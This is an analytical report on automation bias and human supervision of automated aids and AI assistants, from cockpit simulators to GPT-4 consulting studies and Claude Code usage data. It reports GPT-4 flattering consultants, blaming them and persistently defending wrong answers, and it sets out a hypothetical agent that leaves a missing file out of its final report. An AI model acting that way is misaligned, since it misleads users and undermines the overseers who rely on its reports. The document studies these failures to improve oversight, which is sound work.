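The best-known experiments on automation bias compare people who have an aid with people who have none. Skitka tested 80 students, 40 with an aid and 40 without. The comparison with blind obedience near the beginning of this report uses the figures from the aided group. Over eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each, both groups kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button at each waypoint on a map and watched four gauges for readings in the red.

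On the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. When the aid gave one of its six wrong directives, the students followed it 65% of the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. (Skitka's discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%. The error counts give 59%, which also fits their total scores, so the 65% may be the share of wrong directives they followed.)

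The six unannounced events must have been easier than average, because students without an aid handled 97% of them but only 82% of the 88 events that the aid got right. On harder events, students without an aid would have missed more too, and the difference between the groups would probably have been smaller.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the disparity should cause alarm about modern cockpit design. But the aid led to about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and only about six fewer on the 12 it didn't. If people responded to the aid the same way however often it failed, it would have increased correct responses overall as long as it failed on fewer than about one event in five. The Berlin diagnostic aid had a similar break-even failure rate.

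The students gained little else from the aid. They tracked the target no more accurately than the students without it and found the task just as hard. If they had stopped watching the gauges in order to concentrate on steering, their steering should have improved.

Skitka concludes that automation bias is unique to automated settings. The experiment shows that people notice less when something else is watching for them, but it can't establish that the effect requires a machine, because no student had a human assistant. If a second student had called out the events and missed six of them, the student with the joystick might still have stopped watching the gauges.

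### Adding a second person

If one person overlooks an aid's failures, a colleague might catch them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

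The pairs did no better than the people working alone. Across all crews, the average was 1.85 missed events and 3.25 wrong directives followed.

Adding a second person helped surprisingly little. If one person misses 31% of the unannounced events, two people watching independently should both miss only about 10%. An experiment with 48 crews of each size should have detected a difference that large. For a pair to miss 31%, either each member misses about 55% (since 0.55² is about 0.3), or both tend to miss the same events.

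Either could have happened here, because the co-pilots had arithmetic to do and both members of a pair were probably waiting for the same aid to alert them. The result shows that adding a colleague who has other work and relies on the same alarm may not provide much of a second check, but it doesn't prove that people make less effort because they have a colleague.

NASA also ran a companion experiment with professional pilots in two-person crews and found that automation bias persisted. It had no solo pilots for comparison, so it can't show how much the second pilot helped.

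The student experiment also varied the crews' instructions. The researchers told every crew that the aid could be wrong but the instruments were always accurate. They told a third of the crews that they could verify the aid's directives and another third that they must. The remaining third were also told to verify, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
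|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| You must verify, and here are the errors people make | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of the errors made a statistically significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third, but crews who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. The simple order to verify may have helped a little. With about 32 crews per group, the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in errors to a reduction of about one and a half errors. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, right or wrong, so it gave no clue about which ones to doubt. It had no detectable effect on errors.

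None of the instructions reduced omission errors. An operator who gets a wrong directive at least knows which gauge to check, but guarding against a missed event means watching all of them. The Berlin students who experienced missed alarms in training did learn to keep watching, so experiencing that failure may help in a way that being told about it does not.

Making people answer for their work has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots who flew "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. Holding the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern in an after-the-fact analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots also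 tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, much as some Berlin students recalled a normal nitrogen flow.

### Inspecting after someone else

People may work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, done without automation, in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

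Double checks in industry are prone to the same problem, because the second inspector knows that someone has already looked. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, describe an experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see that the first made almost no mistakes. Over time, those who checked second did so less often, and they missed more defects than people who inspected alone.

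Cymek and colleagues then replaced the first inspector with a robot. Their 42 participants, all students, searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred except inside a small square that the student moved with a mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student examined. One group worked alone. The other received boards on which an industrial robot arm had apparently marked the defects already. The researchers had in fact supplied the marks, which were perfect for the first 240 boards but omitted five defects in the last 80.

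| | Alone | After the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the five unmarked defects found | 85% | 66% |
| Average number found | 4.23 | 3.30 |

The students working after the robot and the other students both uncovered roughly 90% of the picture on each board and sped up from about 19 seconds a board to 11. The two groups also gave similar ratings of their effort and of how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot kept up the movements of searching but paid less attention to what they saw, as the Berlin students may have done when they opened readings and missed the contradiction.

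Students in the robot group may have missed an unmarked defect because they had learned to expect none, whether or not they thought of the robot as a teammate. Before that, each had gone through 240 boards without finding one, while students working alone found something to mark on roughly every fourth board. A fairer control group would have worked without a robot on boards that were almost free of defects.

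The evidence for the difference itself is also fairly weak. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test. This is reasonable, since the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The students also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Even if the loss is real, the robot was well worth having. Students working alone found about 80% of the 96 defects in the experiment. The robot marked 91, and the students who checked after it found another 3.3 on average, for a total of 98% if they left the correct marks in place. With full attention, the students would have found about one more, which would matter more on a board for a pacemaker than on one for a toy.

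Unlike the two inspection experiments, a 2020 experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis, which Cymek and colleagues also describe, included both human and robot partners. Participants filled gift bags with cotton balls of specified colours, first alone and then with a person or a robot. Working with either kind of partner did not change how many bags they filled or how many mistakes they made. Those with a robot reported the least effort, but this was only a trend.

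The task may explain why nobody's effort dropped measurably. Filling one bag doesn't fill the next, so every participant's work still counted. By contrast, an inspector who follows a nearly perfect colleague finds almost nothing, so her effort seems wasted until she catches something the colleague missed. Earlier research on human groups had found the most loafing under conditions that included redundant work and a capable partner.

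*Idle Minds* reports a later series of experiments on teams with an AI member, in which the AI's effect on loafing varied. This fits the contrast between bags and circuit boards, so a single figure is unlikely to describe how much people reduce their effort when a machine joins them.

### Diffused responsibility

A person who shares a job may feel less responsible for it and so do less of it. This should happen with both human and automated partners. In Cymek and Manzey's study, second inspectors cut back on checks when they worked after a reliable human colleague, which shows that the effect doesn't require a machine.

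Skitka's questionnaire supports the idea for machines. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events (correlation 0.44) and followed more wrong directives (0.66). But a student who had decided to wait for the aid would probably have agreed with that statement anyway, so her answer may describe her passive style without explaining it. The circuit-board inspectors who worked after the robot missed more defects but felt about as responsible as the rest, which is evidence against a conscious shift of responsibility.

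If diffused responsibility is the cause, making each person's contribution visible should reduce the effect. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams* (2023) recommends this for teams with an AI member. The pilots' results suggest that formal accountability may not be enough. A count of completed checks would also have made the circuit-board inspectors look diligent. Occasionally including a board with a known, unmarked defect would better test whether the inspector is paying attention.

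### Expecting machines to be perfect

Another explanation is the "perfect automation schema", the expectation that machines make no mistakes. If people have this expectation, they would check a machine less than a person at first and lose faith in it more sharply after an error.

Skitka's students underestimated their aid. They thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They also underestimated the accuracy of its directives, at 82%, yet still followed most of the wrong ones. Students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, although Skitka's text describes this relationship the other way round. But their low opinion of the aid could have come from checking it, because people who check more also discover more failures.

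Ross's dissertation tested how people respond when an aid makes a mistake. Participants watched video from ground vehicles searching an office building and looked for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. In the last of four experiments, they received recommendations from two aids of equal or different reliability, which Ross presented as two people, two similar robots or two dissimilar robots. Contrary to what the schema predicts, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate after an obvious error than with a robot that had made the same error.

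The result also seems to conflict with Lewandowsky's experiments, in which trust affected delegation more strongly for automation. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Ross's participants judged one recommendation at a time, and an error that any person should have avoided may count more heavily against a person than against a machine. Lewandowsky's operators decided who should run part of a plant, and taking a job away from a colleague is a bigger step than disagreeing with one recommendation.

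Ross also found that the reliability of one aid affected how much people relied on the other, and that the size and direction of this effect depended on whether the aids were people or robots. An operator with several aids may therefore misjudge a good one because of how reliable the others are.

"Human" is too broad a category for this comparison. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, note that earlier evidence for the schema conflicts with more recent results. In their experiment, participants read simulated X-rays with support from a supposed AI, a human expert or a human novice. This design is better than a plain comparison of person and machine, because someone who prefers an expert to a computer might still prefer the computer to a novice.

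The type of failure could matter too. Kox (2025) observes that people are used to others taking risks and making difficult trade-offs, but may not welcome this from machines. Most automated aids in laboratory studies make only plain errors. But an automated route planner might accept a narrower gap between storms to save fuel, and a pilot might resent that trade-off more than if a human dispatcher had made it.

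### Concern for a colleague's opinion

People may also treat a human partner differently because that partner can form an opinion of them. The best evidence is Lewandowsky's second experiment, where how trustworthy operators thought they appeared affected delegation only when they believed their partner was human. Neither diffused responsibility nor an expectation of machine perfection predicts this difference.

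Social concerns could make either a human or an automated partner the safer one to work with. An overloaded operator who worries about looking incompetent may be slow to hand a job to a colleague, but she can give it to a computer without embarrassment. Recalculating a colleague's figures can also be awkward, since it may look like an accusation, but nobody minds if she recalculates a program's.

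This might partly explain why the cadets checked ALLY's answers to unscheduled requests more than the human assistant's. The simpler explanation is that they knew ALLY's specific weakness, but the experiment can't separate the two. Control rooms have long avoided this awkwardness by making the check routine. Because the SAMPEX pair confirmed every command together, neither person had to decide whether to doubt the other.

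## Consultants and programmers working with AI assistants

People can question a language model about anything, including its mistakes, whereas ALLY could not answer questions about its refusals. Some people do most of the thinking themselves and others accept whatever the model produces, much like the operators in the older experiments. But a person can now also spend an hour arguing with the model without looking at any independent information.

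The main experiments used GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-4o, from 2024. Both were far weaker than the models people use in late 2026, so the results are better evidence about how people behave than about how much their checking helps today.

### A task GPT-4 did well and one it did badly

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) describe a 2023 test of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Every consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in how to prompt it.

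About half of the consultants worked through 18 steps to develop a new shoe for a neglected market. The researchers had tested this task beforehand to make sure that GPT-4 did it well. The other consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. The spreadsheet of sales data looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

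| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: average quality (out of 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe: steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand: average time | 38 min | 31 min | 26 min |
| Brand: quality of the argument (out of 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven ability a "jagged frontier". GPT-4 can do one task well and another badly even when the two seem equally hard to a consultant. Unlike the cadets, who knew which of ALLY's answers to doubt, the consultants had no such guide for GPT-4.

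The BCG training slightly improved the consultants' work on the shoe, but the trained consultants chose the right brand less often than the untrained ones. That difference may be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.08). If it is real, a likely reason is that people who had learned to get more out of GPT-4 handed it more of the analysis. The Berlin students checked more after seeing their aid fail, whereas the BCG training demonstrated effective uses.

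GPT-4 also made wrong answers harder for readers to catch. Graders who did not know the correct brand scored each memo for clarity and persuasiveness. Consultants who chose the wrong brand with GPT-4's help scored roughly 7 after statistical adjustment, while those who chose the right brand without AI scored just under 6.

### Dividing the work, sharing it or handing it over

In a December 2025 working paper, Steven Randazzo, a doctoral researcher at Warwick Business School, and his colleagues analysed how consultants worked on the brand task. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard summarises the paper in *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*. The sample of 244 people equals the number who did the brand task with GPT-4 in the 2023 experiment, so they are almost certainly the same consultants.

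*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorts people by whether they or GPT-4 decided what to do and how to do it. "Centaurs" made both decisions themselves. "Cyborgs" decided what to do but gave GPT-4 much of the control over how, and "self-automators" left both decisions to GPT-4.

| Style | Share | Typical way of working | Correct answers | Persuasiveness | Reported effect on skill |
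|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | Asked for background, methods or edits and did the analysis alone | Most | High | Better knowledge of the subject |
| Cyborg | 60% | Worked with GPT-4 on every step, questioning and revising | Fewer | High | Better use of AI |
| Self-automator | 27% | Pasted in the data and took the answer | Fewer | Lower | None |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) One centaur asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. This is active delegation, since the consultant handed over a small task and kept working with the data. By contrast, 44% of the self-automators submitted GPT-4's output unchanged.

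Candelon and colleagues rank the styles by accuracy without giving percentages, but the totals from the 2023 experiment limit what those percentages could be. About 159 of the 244 consultants, or 65%, chose the right brand. Only about 34 people were centaurs, so even if all of them were right, the other 210 were right about 60% of the time. The centaurs' lead would have to be roughly 17 points to be statistically significant, for example 80% against 63%. In that example, they would still have done no better than the consultants without AI, who were right 84% of the time. Because the task was chosen as one GPT-4 fails at, consultants may have done best by not using GPT-4 for the main question.

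The consultants also chose their own styles. Those who had solved the first task, which they did without AI, were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the brand task, so ability mattered. Some centaurs may have noticed the clue in the interviews early and needed GPT-4 only to polish the memo, in which case their style resulted from finding the right answer.

The experiment could provide better evidence than this. Candelon and colleagues write that participants did not receive different instructions about how to work with AI. But if the sample combines the two GPT-4 conditions, about half of the consultants had training in prompting. Because the researchers assigned the training at random, comparing the number of centaurs among trained and untrained consultants would show whether training changes people's style.

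The effects on skill are less certain than the accuracy ranking. Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that the researchers recorded the conversations and interviewed the consultants afterwards. Recordings and interviews can show that a centaur asked about growth formulas, but showing that she could apply one a month later would require a test.

### Questioning the model instead of the evidence

The cyborgs divided the task into parts, pointed out contradictions and objected to answers they disliked. This looks active, but some of them "validated" an answer by asking GPT-4 to check its own work, which gave them no independent information to check it against. Candelon and colleagues found that GPT-4's confident justifications sometimes convinced cyborgs of a wrong answer.

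In *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Walsh describes a closer analysis of 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers on a clothing-brand task. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the replies. When a consultant first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically gave more statistics to support it. When questioned further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and offered assurances, but kept the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it used a still wider range of arguments. In some replies it blamed the consultant, for example for supposedly not supplying the financial data.

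A reply of this kind contains very little information about whether the answer is right. Suppose a consultant thinks an answer is 60% likely to be correct, and GPT-4 defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Hearing a defence should then raise her estimate only to

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.90) ≈ 61%

But if she assumes that GPT-4 would defend only half of its wrong answers, as an honest colleague might, the same reply raises her estimate to 74%, and a second one raises it to 84%. Her questions were sensible, but the replies gave her almost no reason to become more confident. The percentages are invented, but this kind of overconfidence arises whenever an assistant defends right and wrong answers about equally often and the user assumes otherwise.

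Some Berlin students missed AFIRA's error even though the contradictory reading was in front of them, but a consultant who stays in the chat may never see contradictory evidence. The researchers therefore advise people to check facts outside the conversation. They also suggest having separate AI systems criticise the first one's output, which would help to the extent that the systems make different mistakes.

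This pattern is specific to the 2023 version of GPT-4. A newer model might concede more readily, but that could be just as misleading if it also conceded when it was right. In either case, the consultant would need the interview notes to tell whether the model was right.

### A randomised trial with programmers

The consultant studies did not establish how AI affects people's skills, but Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this directly with 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. None of the programmers had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of them a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct code for both of the study's tasks.

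After a warm-up without AI, the programmers had up to 35 minutes to do the two tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. They had to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, then a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library, but not writing code, because the researchers did not want to penalise small syntax errors.

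The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, which means the AI group's score was about a quarter lower, not "17 percent lower" as press reports describe it. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Because each group had only 26 people, the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 4 to 30 points.

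The groups were not perfectly matched. Before the main task, six people in the group without AI got full marks on a short quiz about this type of programming, compared with three in the AI group. But the AI group was slightly faster in the warm-up, and neither difference looks large enough to explain the result.

The AI group did not finish significantly sooner, even though GPT-4o could have done the whole task in moments. Some participants asked as many as 15 questions, and some spent more than 30% of the available time writing them. Shen and Tamkin attribute the better scores of the group without AI to the errors its members ran into and had to fix themselves.

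Because access to AI was assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that GPT-4o reduced learning in this setting. The loss also affects supervision, since the quiz measured abilities that programmers need when they review AI-written code. They have to read the code, find its faults and know how the library is supposed to work. In the model of checking, weaker learning means a lower *d*, the share of errors that a person catches.

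The Berlin students, by contrast, kept improving while they used an aid, perhaps because checking its diagnoses took the same knowledge as making their own. A programmer could paste in GPT-4o's code without using any knowledge of Trio.

The trial lasted less than a day and tested participants immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether the AI group would have caught up with more practice. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Complete beginners might lose more by using AI, or might make no progress without it.

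### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and grouped the participants who had AI by six patterns of use. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* gives the average time and quiz score for each pattern.

| Pattern | What the programmer did | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had GPT-4o write the code, then asked about it | 24 min | 86% |
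| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about ideas and wrote the code alone | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had GPT-4o write the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Handed over more as the session went on | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had GPT-4o find and fix the errors | 31 min | 24% |

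These differences are much larger than the difference between the randomised groups, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The 26 people were divided among six patterns, an average of just over four per pattern. Quiz scores varied by about 23 points from person to person, so an average based on four people could easily be 20 points too high or too low. The ranking within the top three or the bottom three therefore means little.

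The programmers also chose how to use GPT-4o. Someone who asks only about concepts may already understand enough to write the code. The people who kept asking GPT-4o to fix errors took longest and learned least, but they may have kept asking because they were lost.

The people who delegated and those who questioned the code afterwards both let GPT-4o write it. If the difference in their scores is real, questioning the code added four and a half minutes and more than doubled what people remembered. This would be worth testing in a trial that gives everyone the same AI-written code and tells a randomly chosen half to ask how it works before moving on.

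Questioning a model seems to have helped these programmers, although it misled some of the consultants. The most important difference is probably that GPT-4 was likely to be wrong about the brands, while GPT-4o was right about Trio, so its explanations taught the programmers something true. They could also run the code, which gave them evidence from outside the conversation.

### Approving less and interrupting more

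Since then, many programmers have moved from chat assistants to agents, which read files, run commands and change code on their own. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before each of these actions unless the user told it not to. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so how they supervise it matters a good deal.

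Anthropic published data on these habits in February 2026. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code proceed without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

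The change in settings could explain some of the extra interruptions. A user who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but a user who has given up that control has to interrupt. Suppose that this were the whole explanation, so that new and experienced users interrupted equally often under the same setting. Let *a* be the percentage of turns they interrupt with automatic approval and *m* the percentage with manual approval. If sessions have about the same number of turns, then

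0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9

which gives *a* = 21 and *m* = 1. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often with automatic approval. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons too. They may set harder tasks, or they may have learned what a mistake looks like in its early stages. People who dislike the tool may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions, in which case the two groups differ in more than experience.

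Giving up approvals is a smaller step towards passivity than it appears, because users often approve actions without checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 100 would do damage, a user who refuses three in 100 might be stopping every harmful action, or refusing at random and stopping 3% of them. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

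Interrupting is better evidence of attention, since nothing prompts the user to do it. A programmer who lets the agent work, follows what it does and stops it when it goes wrong carries out two of the five steps of supervisory control, monitoring and intervening. In this active style, she decides when to look, and she spends less time than she would approving every command.

The data can't show how many experienced users work like this. A user might interrupt because she caught an error, or only because she had forgotten to mention something. During an uninterrupted turn, she may have been reading every line or away from the screen. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, went from less than 25 minutes in October 2025 to more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Few people can watch a screen that long, as Bainbridge pointed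 out in 1983. A user who comes back only when something has visibly broken is working passively, even if she then interrupts.

The figures also don't show how interruptions affect results. Interrupting more often may not help, since the vehicle operators who intervened too often did worse than those who waited for prompts. To find out, Anthropic would need to compare the finished code of people who interrupted often with that of people who seldom did, on similar tasks.

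The meaning of the settings has also changed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the shift may have come from people adjusting the tool to their preferences. Anthropic has since made "auto mode", which removes most of the approvals, the default on several plans. Users who start in auto mode may never have considered whether to delegate, whereas earlier users had to choose to turn approvals off.

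### Obstacles the agent leaves out

Someone who doesn't watch an agent work has to rely on its final report. That is risky if the agent runs into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and does not mention it.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to total a year's sales from twelve monthly files, and the August file is missing. If the agent reports this, she can find the file. If it instead adds up the other eleven and reports the result as the year's total, she has no reason to doubt it and makes an omission error, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce an event.

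An effective check has to start from what the work should contain, because the problem is something missing from the report. She could ask for each month's total separately, or count the files before she delegates the job. Reading the report more carefully wouldn't help her, and interrupting the agent would help only if she happened to be watching when it looked for the August file.

Asking the agent to list everything it could not do may also help. But the agent writes that list itself, so the list gives her no independent way to find what the agent leaves out.

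### When the model is the better judge

All this assumes that the person's checking improves the results. If the model is better at the task than the person, the person may overrule more right answers than wrong ones.

Research from before the current generation of models supports this objection. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

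Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw predictions from an AI that was right 73% of the time, then gave their own answers.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was 73% accurate on both tasks. People must have corrected at least 63% of its errors to reach 90% with the birds. If they corrected a fifth of its errors with the reviews, they must also have overruled about 13% of its right answers to end up at 69%. The difference came from how well people could tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

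Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which is discouraging for Wickens and colleagues' proposal that aids should indicate when they are unsure. However, in more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned particular parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. They showed a small gain that could be due to chance, so the pooled results barely test the centaurs' way of working.

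The brand task is an exception to the general pattern. The consultants were good at it, and the researchers had chosen it because GPT-4 was not, yet the consultants did worse with access to GPT-4. Better judgement helps only if people keep using it, and GPT-4's fluent analysis gave many consultants a reason to stop.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compares how well people, models, and people working with models predict events, using GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. The models alone had an average error score of 5.5, where lower is better. The 24 "automators" who worked with a model scored 10.4, which was better than people without AI but nearly double the models' average error. Only the nine "cyborgs" beat the average model, with a score of 3.8.

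The automators' score suggests that a passive person with a good model can do worse than the model alone. The automators may have asked worse questions than the researchers did, or altered the answers for no good reason. The cyborgs' result is encouraging but tentative. The two best models scored 4.6 on their own, and the cyborgs' lead over them was not statistically significant. The nine cyborgs also scored higher than the others on intellectual humility, a readiness to accept that one may be wrong, so they may have done well because of their character rather than their working style. Among people using AI, cognitive ability did not predict accuracy.

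Anthropic's data on auto mode support the objection more strongly. Anthropic found that auto mode matched or beat manual review by users on every measure it tested. The result is plausible given how rarely users refuse anything, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, but these customers chose to adopt it and may already have been busier.

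The best counter-evidence comes from medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than people or models alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

A simple case shows how weaker judges can improve a stronger one. Let a model answer yes-or-no questions with accuracy *a*, and let two doctors, each with accuracy *q*, overrule it only when both disagree with it. If all their errors are independent, the doctors correct a share (1 − *a*)*q*² of the answers and spoil a share *a*(1 − *q*)². They do more good than harm if

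*q* / (1 − *q*) > √(*a* / (1 − *a*))

If the model is right 90% of the time, each doctor needs to be right more than 75% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, each needs to be right more than about 91% of the time. The doctors can therefore be somewhat less accurate than the model, but they need to reach their own diagnoses before they see the model's, because a doctor who reads its answer first will tend to repeat its errors.

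The objection is therefore strongest when a person rejudges the same evidence that a better model has already judged. It is much weaker when the person has different evidence, or when an answer is easier to check than to produce. The manager doesn't have to be better at accounting than the agent to notice that August is missing. A programmer can test code she could not have written, and a consultant may know something about the client that nobody put in the spreadsheet.

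Even these easier checks require some understanding of the work. A programmer has to know what the code should do to notice that a test is missing. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the people who left the coding to GPT-4o scored only 39% on the quiz.
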